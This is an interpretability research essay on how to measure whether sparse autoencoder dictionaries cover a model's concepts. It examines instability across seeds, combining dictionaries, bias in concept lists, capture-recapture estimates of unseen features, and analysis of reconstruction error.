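### When the space recurs but the latents do not

A latent may fail to reappear because the new dictionary ignores that part of the activations, or because it divides the same part up differently. Suppose one dictionary has three latents along the axes of a three-dimensional space, with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A second dictionary has these three instead:

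$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,\,2,\,-1),\qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,\,2,\,2),\qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,\,-1,\,2).$$

The second dictionary's three latents are also perpendicular to one another and have length 1, and they span the same space as the first dictionary's. But the highest cosine between a latent in the first dictionary and one in the second is 0.67, so none of them match at a threshold of 0.7. If a listed concept lies along the first axis, one latent in the first dictionary matches it exactly, while the second dictionary needs to combine all three of its latents to represent it.

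Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that, in GPT-2, much of the disagreement between runs comes from different choices of directions within a shared subspace. When they compared equal numbers of stable and unstable latents, the unstable ones effectively used about 500 of the 768 dimensions, while the stable ones used about 620. The main dimensions of the unstable set in one run also accounted well for the unstable latents in other runs. However, 500 dimensions are most of the space, so some overlap between runs would occur anyway.

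An artificial example with 100 features in 32 dimensions gives clearer support. Of these features, 80 point in general directions and 20 lie in a single plane. Dictionaries trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the other 20 reappeared across seeds only about a quarter of the time. The latents for these 20 still occupied a similar subspace in different runs, so the dictionaries did recover the plane. A test with the full list of 100 would therefore mark many of the 20 as missing, and which ones could change with the seed.

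They do not claim that every unstable latent arises in this way. But the account is plausible for concepts such as weekdays and years, because Bhalla and colleagues found that many overlapping latents cover each concept's shape. A fixed number of latents can be placed along a curve in many ways, and little in training favors one placement over another.

### Stable latents and stable coverage

The share of concepts that stay covered can be higher than the share of latents that recur, because several different latents may satisfy the criterion for one concept. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary had eleven latents for San Francisco, and under their rule any one of them could be enough. If each had an independent 30% chance of reappearing, at least one would reappear 98% of the time. A latent can also change direction enough to fail the matching test but still fire on the right examples.

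Coverage can also vary more across seeds than the latents do. In the synthetic experiment by Chanin and colleagues, a latent had a perfect decoder direction but did not activate on a fifth of the cases where its feature was present. Two dictionaries could both contain that direction but differ in absorption, so that the latent's F1 passes the threshold in only one of them. Gerasimov and colleagues, who compare only decoder directions, would count the two latents as a match.

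An average coverage figure does not reveal whether the covered concepts stay the same. Suppose five dictionaries, trained from five seeds, each cover 60% of a list on average. One possibility is that every dictionary finds the same 60% and misses the same 40%. Another is that each dictionary has a 60% chance of finding any given concept, independently of the others. Over $n$ seeds, the share found at least once and the share found every time are then

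$$\text{union} = 1-(1-0.6)^n, \qquad \text{intersection} = 0.6^n.$$

The third row of this table is a mixture of the two cases.

| How the concepts behave | One dictionary, on average | Found by at least one of five | Found by all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% always found, 40% never | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Every concept found with probability 0.6 | 60% | 99% | 8% |
| 50% always found, 20% found half the time, 30% never | 60% | 69% | 51% |

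In the first case, retraining the dictionary would not help someone whose concept is missing. In the second, at least one of five runs would almost certainly cover it, but a published list of covered concepts would be a poor guide to what the next run will cover. The third is closest to how latents behaved in GPT-2, where most recurred either nearly always or hardly ever, though concepts may not behave the same way.

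The variation in the score between seeds gives some evidence of whether the covered concepts change, but this evidence is weak for long lists. In the second case, the standard deviation of coverage between seeds would be about 5 percentage points for 100 concepts but only about 1.5 points for 1,000, because gains and losses mostly cancel out. The score could therefore stay nearly the same even if many concepts were covered with one seed and not with another.

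### What do scores from several seeds show?

The best available evidence comes from the comparison of seven designs by Choi and colleagues, who trained each one from three seeds. For the image model CLIP, they measured how far the dictionaries agreed and how well single latents identified the classes in six collections of photographs. The second measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. These are the results for dictionaries with 12,288 latents:

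| Design | Average cosine of paired latents | Best latent, with spread over seeds | Best five latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.27 | 0.42 ± 0.01 | 0.46 |
| BatchTopK | 0.48 | 0.45 ± 0.00 | 0.52 |
| ReLU | 0.53 | 0.48 ± 0.01 | 0.55 |
| TopK | 0.56 | 0.46 ± 0.01 | 0.53 |
| iSAE | 0.68 | 0.24 ± 0.01 | 0.50 |
| MP-SAE | 0.69 | 0.49 ± 0.01 | 0.57 |
| ConSDL | 0.78 | 0.52 ± 0.01 | 0.55 |

Matryoshka dictionaries had little in common from one seed to the next, but their probing scores were almost identical, so a stable average evidently does not require stable latents. Consistent latents can also score poorly. The iSAE design is meant to improve consistency and allows latents to have negative strengths. Its latents agreed better across seeds than those of most other designs, yet its best single latents were by far the worst at identifying classes. One latent may represent one thing when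 its strength is positive and another when it is negative, which would hurt a single-latent test. With five latents, iSAE's score was much closer to those of the other designs.

Excluding iSAE, designs that agreed more across seeds tended to have better single latents on CLIP. This pattern did not hold for text, where most designs scored about the same on the 113 probe datasets.

The spread on those text datasets also roughly limits how much the scores for individual concepts can have varied. For every design, the average AUROC had a standard deviation across seeds of less than 0.005. If the score for each dataset varied independently, its standard deviation could be up to about $0.005\times\sqrt{113}$, or 0.05, which is enough to move a concept from 0.78 to 0.83, across a threshold of 0.8. But if the best latent for each concept alternated at random between 0.95 and 0.55, the average would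 have a standard deviation of about 0.02, well above what was observed. It therefore looks unlikely that most of the covered concepts change between seeds on these datasets, though three seeds allow only a rough estimate. Concepts rarer than most of these might also vary more.

Ghosh and colleagues also found that dictionaries with different latents can have similar probing accuracy, in this case when they varied the amount of training data. On Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK dictionaries trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens had about the same one-latent probing accuracy as a reference dictionary trained on 500 million. But the share of latents with a strict match in the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. A dictionary can therefore do about as well as the reference on these concepts with almost none of its latents. The researchers compared each dictionary with the reference,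 not with a second run on the same amount of data, so these results do not measure the effect of the seed alone.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, as the amount of data grows, a dictionary trained on a random portion of it converges to the same latents as one trained on all of it. One condition is that the best possible dictionary is unique, apart from the order of its latents. The recurring subspaces in GPT-2 suggest that this condition may not hold everywhere, because if several sets of directions reconstruct a subspace equally well, more data will not determine which set training finds.

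Patil and colleagues came close to testing directly whether coverage is stable across seeds. For each equation they had a list of physical quantities, such as the gradient of the solution or the position of a moving wave, and for each network they had three dictionaries trained from different seeds. Individual latents matched some of these quantities with correlations as high as 0.95. But the team compared the quantities with the latents of only one dictionary per network, so it is unknown whether the other two contained equally good matches. They do report that when they retrain the network, the effect of removing a matched latent stays concentrated in a similar share of the domain, but retraining the network is a different test from retraining the dictionary.

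None of these studies reports which concepts on a fixed list each seed covers. A table with one row per concept and one column per seed would be enough, and Choi and colleagues could have made one from their existing probing runs. The table would show which of the three cases above is closest to the truth, and the overlap between columns could help estimate how many concepts every run missed.

### Combining dictionaries

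If different seeds find different concepts, using several dictionaries together should increase coverage. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) proposes two ways to combine them. Naive bagging trains dictionaries from different seeds and joins their latents into one large dictionary. Boosting trains them in sequence, with each new dictionary learning to reconstruct what the earlier ones failed to reconstruct, so it should be less likely to learn the same things again.

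Under a single-latent rule, a joined dictionary contains the best latent of every member, so it covers every concept that any member covers. Joining five dictionaries of 16,384 latents each gives one with 81,920 latents, and about five times as many are active on each input. A fair test would therefore compare it with a single dictionary of the same size and with a random baseline that has as many chances to match a concept by luck.

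If 35% of the latents in each of Paulo and Belrose's nine dictionaries had no match in the others, the nine together contained about 100,000 unmatched latents, three times the size of one dictionary. But many of these may be different ways to divide the same subspaces, and these would add few new concepts.

Gerasimov and colleagues combine dictionaries from several runs without making the result larger. They pool the latents, remove near-duplicates and estimate how often each remaining latent recurs. They then briefly train a new dictionary, on about 2 million tokens, starting from the 16,384 latents that recur most often. It reconstructs nearly as well as an ordinary TopK dictionary. One-latent probing accuracy rose from 0.656 to 0.673, while scores on the two removal tests fell slightly. They give no spread for these figures, so the differences may not be meaningful.

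This method keeps the latents that nearly every run finds and drops those that only a few runs find, including any good latent for a rare concept that just one seed learned. Someone who wants repeatable results might accept that, but searching the whole pool is a better way to find a particular rare concept. The brief training also made some of the selected latents less likely to recur in other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions help with reconstruction and are not just noise.

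### Do more consistent dictionaries cover more?

Other methods try to make a single run more repeatable. The simplest is to penalize large weights. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) tests this on TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M. With a small penalty on the squared weights, the share of alive latents that passed the strict matching test across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

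However, with 40 active latents per token, the number of alive latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699. (Jedryszek and Crook count a latent as alive if its encoder and decoder directions are at least slightly aligned, not if it fires on a sample.) If the 35% applies at this setting, about 600 latents were shared, up from at most about 330 without the penalty, but the dictionary had only a tenth as many latents to cover everything else. By the frequency rule that Templeton and colleagues found, a concept would have to be about ten times as common as before to be covered.

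Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary dictionary with about 1,500 latents might do as well, but they did not train one for comparison. The dictionaries with the penalty were often among the best in their benchmark tests, which included sparse probing. Steering the model with the surviving latents succeeded in 13.0% of attempts, compared with 6.3% without the penalty. But these rates count only latents with a valid explanation. Of the 300 latents sampled from each dictionary, only 185 had one in the smaller dictionary with the penalty, compared with all 300 in the dictionary without it.

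Archetypal SAEs, which Fel, Lubana and colleagues introduced in 2025 for image models, summarise the activations by a set of typical points and build each latent's direction as a weighted average of those points. Tying the directions to the data in this way gives the starting weights less influence. The constraint still allows latents for ordinary concepts, because the average of all activations that contain a concept is itself a weighted average of data points. It is hard to say whether the method improves coverage of a list. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from it on text, and Choi and colleagues could not get it to run stably enough to include in their comparison.

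ConSDL, Choi and colleagues' encoder-free design, has the strongest evidence on both counts. They argue that an ordinary encoder estimates the latents' strengths poorly, and that training then fits the directions to these poor estimates. Their method solves for the strengths on each input, then recalculates them without the sparsity penalty to undo the shrinkage that the penalty causes. Finally, it updates the directions, with a further penalty on latents that fire together and point in nearly the same direction.

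The paired directions had an average cosine of 0.84 across two image models and two language models, and the best competing design was only about 2% lower. The lead grew to about 13% in a comparison of how the strengths of paired latents varied from input to input, which is closer to what a coverage test measures.

Near-duplicate latents can make an agreement score misleading. When Choi and colleagues left out the penalty on near-duplicates on CLIP, the average cosine between runs rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but about 45% of the latents were near-duplicates of others. Copies of the same direction are easy to match across runs, and they take up latents that could have represented other concepts.

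On real models, better agreement did not consistently improve sparse probing. ConSDL had the best single latents on CLIP, but on the other image model and both language models it matched the best designs or did slightly worse. One reason may be that its latents are narrower. A ReLU dictionary for CLIP had one latent for beer bottles, while ConSDL had five related ones, for things like bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. For the largest Pythia-160M dictionaries, ConSDL also took about ten times as long per token to train as TopK, and about 22 times as long to compute the strengths afterwards.

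In synthetic data, where the full list of features is known, coverage did improve. Choi and colleagues created between 3,072 and 12,288 features in 768 dimensions and varied how much more common some were than others. ConSDL recovered nearly all of them in each of 16 settings, including those where the other designs did badly. Across all designs and settings, dictionaries that agreed more across seeds tended to recover the true directions better, with a correlation of 0.90. Choi and colleagues therefore suggest using agreement as a complementary measure for real models, where nobody knows the true features.

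But the features in this data occur independently of one another. When concepts often occur together, as in language, the training objective favors mixing or absorbing them whatever the seed, so different seeds may produce the same error. Two dictionaries with the same mixed latent would match perfectly, but neither would have a separate latent for either concept.

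## What can a list say about concepts nobody listed?

The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for about 60% of London's boroughs. We can't conclude from this that it had latents for about 60% of everything the model represents, because the boroughs aren't a random sample of the model's concepts. Nobody can draw such a sample, because there is no complete list of the model's concepts to draw it from.

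### The error that a longer list does not reduce

If someone could draw $n$ concepts at random and found a share $p$ of them covered, the standard error of that share would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{32}} \approx 0.09.$$

With 32 concepts, the true figure would probably lie between 43% and 77%. With 3,200, the margin of error would shrink from 17 percentage points to less than 2.

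London has only 32 boroughs, so as a statement about boroughs the 60% has no sampling error at all. The nine points matter only if the boroughs stand for something larger, and then the way they were chosen matters more. Let $q_c$ be the chance that concept $c$ gets onto a list, and let $y_c$ be 1 if the dictionary covers it and 0 if not. Coverage measured on such lists will average about

$$\bar{y} + \frac{\text{Cov}(q,\,y)}{\bar{q}},$$

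where $\bar{y}$ is the true coverage and $\bar{q}$ the average chance of being listed. The second term is the bias. It is zero only if a concept's chance of being listed has nothing to do with whether the dictionary covers it, and it stays the same however long the list is.

Suppose 10% of concepts are easy to list, and a dictionary covers 80% of those but only 10% of the others. Every list will show coverage of about 80%, but the true figure is 17%. Someone who sees only the lists cannot rule out any true figure from 8% (if the dictionary covers none of the others) to 98% (if it covers them all).

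"60% of all concepts" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the share of distinct concepts or the share of their occurrences. If there were a billion concepts whose frequencies followed Zipf's law, a dictionary with a latent for each of the million most common would cover 0.1% of the concepts but about 68% of their occurrences. The share of occurrences is the relevant figure for explaining a typical sentence, but neither figure is much use to someone watching for one rare behaviour.

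The number of latents cannot serve as the total either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the researcher chooses a dictionary's width, which is distinct from the unknown number of features.

### Which concepts get onto lists

The choices that make these measurements cleaner also leave concepts out. Templeton and colleagues chose concepts whose names are single words with few other meanings, so that a text search could count them. Labelled datasets need a category people can agree on and enough examples to train a probe. Researchers usually run RAVEL, the benchmark for facts about cities and other entities, on the entities about which the model is most accurate.

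Some latents respond to concepts that hardly anyone would think to list. Paulo and Belrose describe one that fires on "the" and other common words in formal legal language, such as disclaimers and licensing terms. A language model predicted the latent's firing from that description with a score of 0.91. The latent's assigned partner in a dictionary trained from another seed responded to punctuation and short connecting words instead.

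Lists favour common concepts, which raises measured coverage because those concepts get latents first. But they also favour broad everyday categories, such as animals or harmful requests, which lowers coverage because these are most affected by splitting and absorption. The network may use narrower categories that have excellent latents but no English name. Coverage of unlisted concepts could therefore be higher or lower than the measured figure.

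Researchers can reduce frequency bias by reporting coverage separately for each range of concept frequency. Elements, cities, animals and foods all had a similar threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet, which gives some reason to expect the same of, say, composers. Whether the threshold also holds for concepts without names is unknown, because the frequency estimates came from searching for names.

### Using a larger dictionary as the list

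The latents of a larger dictionary for the same activations can serve as a list of concepts that nobody had to write. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. They added the 1,536 latents of the second-smallest dictionary to the smallest dictionary, one at a time, to see which lowered its average error. The table sorts these latents by their highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smallest dictionary.

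| Highest cosine similarity | Latents | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or below ("novel") | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 ("reconstruction") | 879 | 281 | 598 |

One of the novel latents fires on "make sure". Its nearest neighbour in the small dictionary, with a cosine similarity of 0.35, fires on words like "suggest" and "note". When the "make sure" latent was active, error was higher by 0.59 for the small dictionary and by 0.29 for the larger one.

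By the cosine rule, the small dictionary has a counterpart for 57% of the larger one's 1,536 latents. The other 657 are novel, which is 43%, although Bussmann and Leask put the novel share at about 35% in their summary. Judged by the effect on the error, the small dictionary has a counterpart for only 41%, because 909 of the latents improved the reconstruction and so count as novel. All of these figures measure coverage relative to the larger dictionary, so they don't account for concepts that both dictionaries lack.

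They then built up a pool, starting from the smallest dictionary and adding from each larger one only the latents with a cosine below 0.7 to everything already there. The pool sizes they report imply the following:

| Dictionaries added | Latents in them | New to the pool | Share new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 1,536 | 657 | 43% |
| 3,072 to 12,288 | 21,504 | 9,060 | 42% |
| 24,576 and 49,152 | 73,728 | 29,729 | 40% |

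If there were little left to find, the share of new latents should drop, but it hardly does. However, a new direction may not represent a new concept. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary needs six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can have nine, one for each coloured shape, with only one active at a time. It is sparser but represents nothing that the small one did not. If the directions for the parts are perpendicular, a latent for "blue square" has a cosine of 0.71 with "blue" and with "square", just above the threshold. A latent for "large blue square" has a cosine of 0.58 with each of its three parts and would count as new.

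Leask and colleagues call the small dictionary that split the "Einstein" latent into parts a meta-SAE. It gives a rough idea of how much of a large dictionary consists of such combinations. It used 2,304 units to represent the directions of 49,152 latents, with about four active for each latent, and explained 55% of the variance of those directions. Its units resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

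The parts of the "Einstein" latent also included astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The parts of "Android" were mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. These parts are recognisable, but they don't single out Einstein or Android, and 45% of the variance remains unexplained, which might be specific to the concept or might be noise. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size yields a complete set of indivisible units, though they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries. *Llama Scope*, a set of public dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, likewise reports that splitting reveals new features.

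### Do larger dictionaries keep what smaller ones found?

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea of indivisible units. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few "atoms" from a very long list, and prove that dictionaries of increasing size then recover the atoms roughly in order of frequency. Let $p_i$ be the frequency of atom $i$, and let $T(m)$ be the combined frequency of all the atoms beyond the $m$ most common. A well-trained dictionary of size $m$ is certain to recover atom $i$ if

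$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

for some constant $C$. The reason is that a dictionary with too few latents has to make errors on the rare atoms anyway. Giving up a common atom would add an error that is large by comparison, while giving up a rare one would add little.

If this held for language models, a dictionary that covers the listed concepts down to a certain frequency should also cover the unlisted ones above that frequency. But the guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the $i$th most common atom falls as $i^{-1.5}$, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only as the cube root of the number of latents $m$, or roughly a hundred atoms for a million latents. In simulations, the dictionaries recovered far more. The proof also requires that any two atoms sometimes occur apart, although a second version allows for a general concept that is present whenever a specific one is.

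Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two models that turn a whole text into one vector, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger dictionaries. When they trained dictionaries on different collections of text, 26 to 59% of the directions matched. The share of principal components that matched was usually near zero and never above 15%.

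Peng and colleagues also tracked concepts at several levels, such as "starts with a" and "starts with ap". The latent for the letter got worse as dictionaries grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries were allowed as many active latents as the largest, so they suspect that splitting comes mainly from too strict a limit on active latents. This could explain part of the disagreement with Leask and colleagues, whose GPT-2 dictionaries all had an L0 of about 35 to 44, while Peng and colleagues raised L0 from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew. The models also differ, and a vector for a whole text may be easier to divide up than the activation for a single token.

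70% of the 4,096 latents persist, so about 2,900 directions are dependable. This does not show how many of the other 128,000 latents in the largest dictionary are dependable, or how many atoms that dictionary is missing.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

A dictionary's error can be examined without any list, since it contains whatever the dictionary failed to represent. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to separate missing features from other causes of error in dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. If a dictionary has no latent for a direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1, and the other directions are nearly perpendicular to it, the reconstruction will lack roughly

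$$(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}.$$

This is a linear function of the activation $\mathbf{x}$, so a linear regression from activations to errors should predict it. Engels and colleagues found that such regressions predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, depending on the dictionary. Some of this could have come from reconstructions being too short, by about 10% in the Gemma dictionaries. If all of it did, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine near 1, but the cosine was about 0.5.

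In the middle layers, as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0, the part that a linear regression could not predict stayed about the same size, and only the predictable part shrank. Engels and colleagues infer that the features still to be learned are mostly in the predictable part, and that much of the unpredictable part would remain at any dictionary size.

They checked this by training a new dictionary on each part. The one trained on the predictable part left less variance unexplained (54% against 59%), and explanations of its latents were about 5 percentage points more accurate. These differences are in the expected direction but small, so the unpredictable part may also contain some missing features.

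Neither part can be converted into a number of concepts. Suppose a concept occurs once in 10 million tokens and accounts for 5% of the variance of the activations where it occurs. Leaving it out of the dictionary raises the unexplained variance by 0.0000005 percentage points, so a million such omissions would add half a percentage point. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance. The unexplained part, at most 35%, could come from up to 70 million such omissions, or from none if the error has other causes.

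The error on particular tokens is more informative than the average. Bussmann and Leask saw a clear gap for "make sure" when they compared the places where the phrase occurs with the places where it does not. They knew where to look because the larger dictionary had a latent for it. Engels and colleagues found that larger dictionaries mostly do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones, so a small dictionary could show where a large one is likely to fail, but not whether a missing concept is the reason.

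### Estimating the unseen

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count animals they cannot all catch. They mark $n_1$ fish in a lake, release them, and later catch $n_2$, of which $m$ have marks. If the share of marked fish in the second catch equals their share in the lake, the lake holds about

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1\,n_2}{m}$$

fish. Two dictionaries trained from different seeds could serve as the two catches. For the pair for Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents each and 30% of them shared, the formula gives

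$$\hat{N} = \frac{131{,}072 \times 131{,}072}{0.30 \times 131{,}072} \approx 437{,}000.$$

Each dictionary would then contain 30% of the total, and about 214,000 features would be in neither. This calculation is only an illustration, and several of its assumptions fail.

The formula requires every feature to be equally likely to appear in each run. In Paulo and Belrose's nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, two runs shared 42% of their latents. If chances were equal and independent, only $0.58^8$, or 1.3%, of latents would have no match in any of the other eight runs, but about 35% had none. The formula would give a total of 78,000 for Pythia, yet about 103,000 latents appeared in only one of the nine dictionaries. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* also reports that most latents in GPT-2 recur either nearly always or hardly ever. When chances are this unequal, easily found features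 make up most of the overlap, and the estimate is too low.

The assumption that latents are separate individuals, as fish are, pushes the estimate the other way. Different latents may be different ways to divide the same subspace. A plane has no fixed number of directions, so new runs could produce "new" latents in it indefinitely. A feature shaped like a curve or surface can also occupy many latents, a possibility Michaud and colleagues consider in their account of scaling.

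The estimated number of fish in a lake should not depend on the size of the catch. If each catch doubled, the share of marked fish in the second should double too. In the Pythia dictionaries, the share of latents in common fell as the number of latents rose, so the estimated total would grow faster than the dictionaries. The estimate would also leave out any feature that this kind of training can never find, however many runs were made.

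Ecologists can allow for unequal chances of detection. *Local Log-linear Models for Capture-Recapture* (2013) estimates the number of bird species in North America from three years of a breeding survey, in which observers recorded 664 species, 581 of them every year. The method lets the chance of detection depend on how often observers saw a species. The natural counterpart for latents is how often they fire, and Song and colleagues found that the link between frequency and recurrence gets stronger as dictionaries grow. But Paulo and Belrose saw many unmatched latents that fired more often than the shared ones, so frequency would account for only part of the difference in detection chances.

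We can estimate more reliably how many new latents one more run would find. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, study the case where each observation can have many features, as each run's dictionary has many latents, and where some features may be more common than others. They estimate the number of new features in the next observation by dividing the number of features seen exactly once by the number of observations. For the nine Pythia runs, that gives 103,000 / 9, or about 11,500 new latents in a tenth run.

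Training the tenth dictionary can check a forecast like this. Statisticians run the same kind of check on Shakespeare's vocabulary. *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) tests estimators by predicting how many new words appear in further text. Its own estimator came closest to the truth, especially when the further text was at least as long as the first. Estimates of all the words Shakespeare knew, including those he never used, cannot be checked this way. One such estimate, from 1976, is 66,534 words. Estimates of the total number of features in a model cannot be checked this way either. No published study appears to have applied estimators of new items or of totals to sparse dictionaries.

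### Letting a language model propose the concepts

A language model can write a much longer list than a person can, along with test examples for each entry. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) have a language model write new texts that resemble those on which a latent fires, then measure how reliably the latent fires on them. The method needs no written description of the latent and can expose one that misses many of its cases. But it starts from existing latents, so it cannot find a concept that has no latent.

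To find those, the search could start from randomly chosen tokens. For each token, a language model would name the concepts that matter there, and the researcher would look for a latent for each. Common concepts would come up more often, so the plain average would estimate the share of occurrences covered. Weighting each concept by the inverse of its frequency $f_c$ would turn this into an estimate of the share of concepts:

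$$\frac{\sum_c y_c/f_c}{\sum_c 1/f_c}.$$

Concepts on this list have a known chance of selection, which the sampling argument requires and an ordinary list lacks. But the weights become very large for rare concepts, so a few that happen to be selected could decide the result, and a concept that never comes up has no weight. The language model can also propose only concepts it can put into words, and it may write typical examples on which a latent is most likely to fire.

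A search could instead start from failures, by collecting the tokens where replacing the activation with its reconstruction most harms the model's next-token prediction. A language model would then look for what these tokens have in common, and a supervised probe could test whether the activations carry the proposed concept. This would focus the search on places where the reconstruction demonstrably loses something. But it would favour common and strongly represented concepts, and some of the failures would be unrelated to a missing concept.

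### What a missing latent and a full score permit

A dictionary is incomplete under the chosen criterion if a probe detects even one listed concept in the activations and no single latent or small group of latents does. This holds even if the list is biased. If the missing concept is rare, other concepts of the same kind and frequency are probably missing too, although one gap isn't enough to estimate how many.

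A full score supports much less. If a dictionary covered all of 100 concepts drawn at random, we could be 95% confident that it lacked no more than about 3% of the rest, since a larger gap would probably have shown up. In a model with a million concepts, that would still allow about 30,000 missing ones. This limit does not apply to a list that someone chose. A full score on such a list is only a reason to expect that the dictionary covers similar concepts that are at least as common. Someone who needs a latent for deception therefore has to test for it directly, even if the dictionary scores well on cities.
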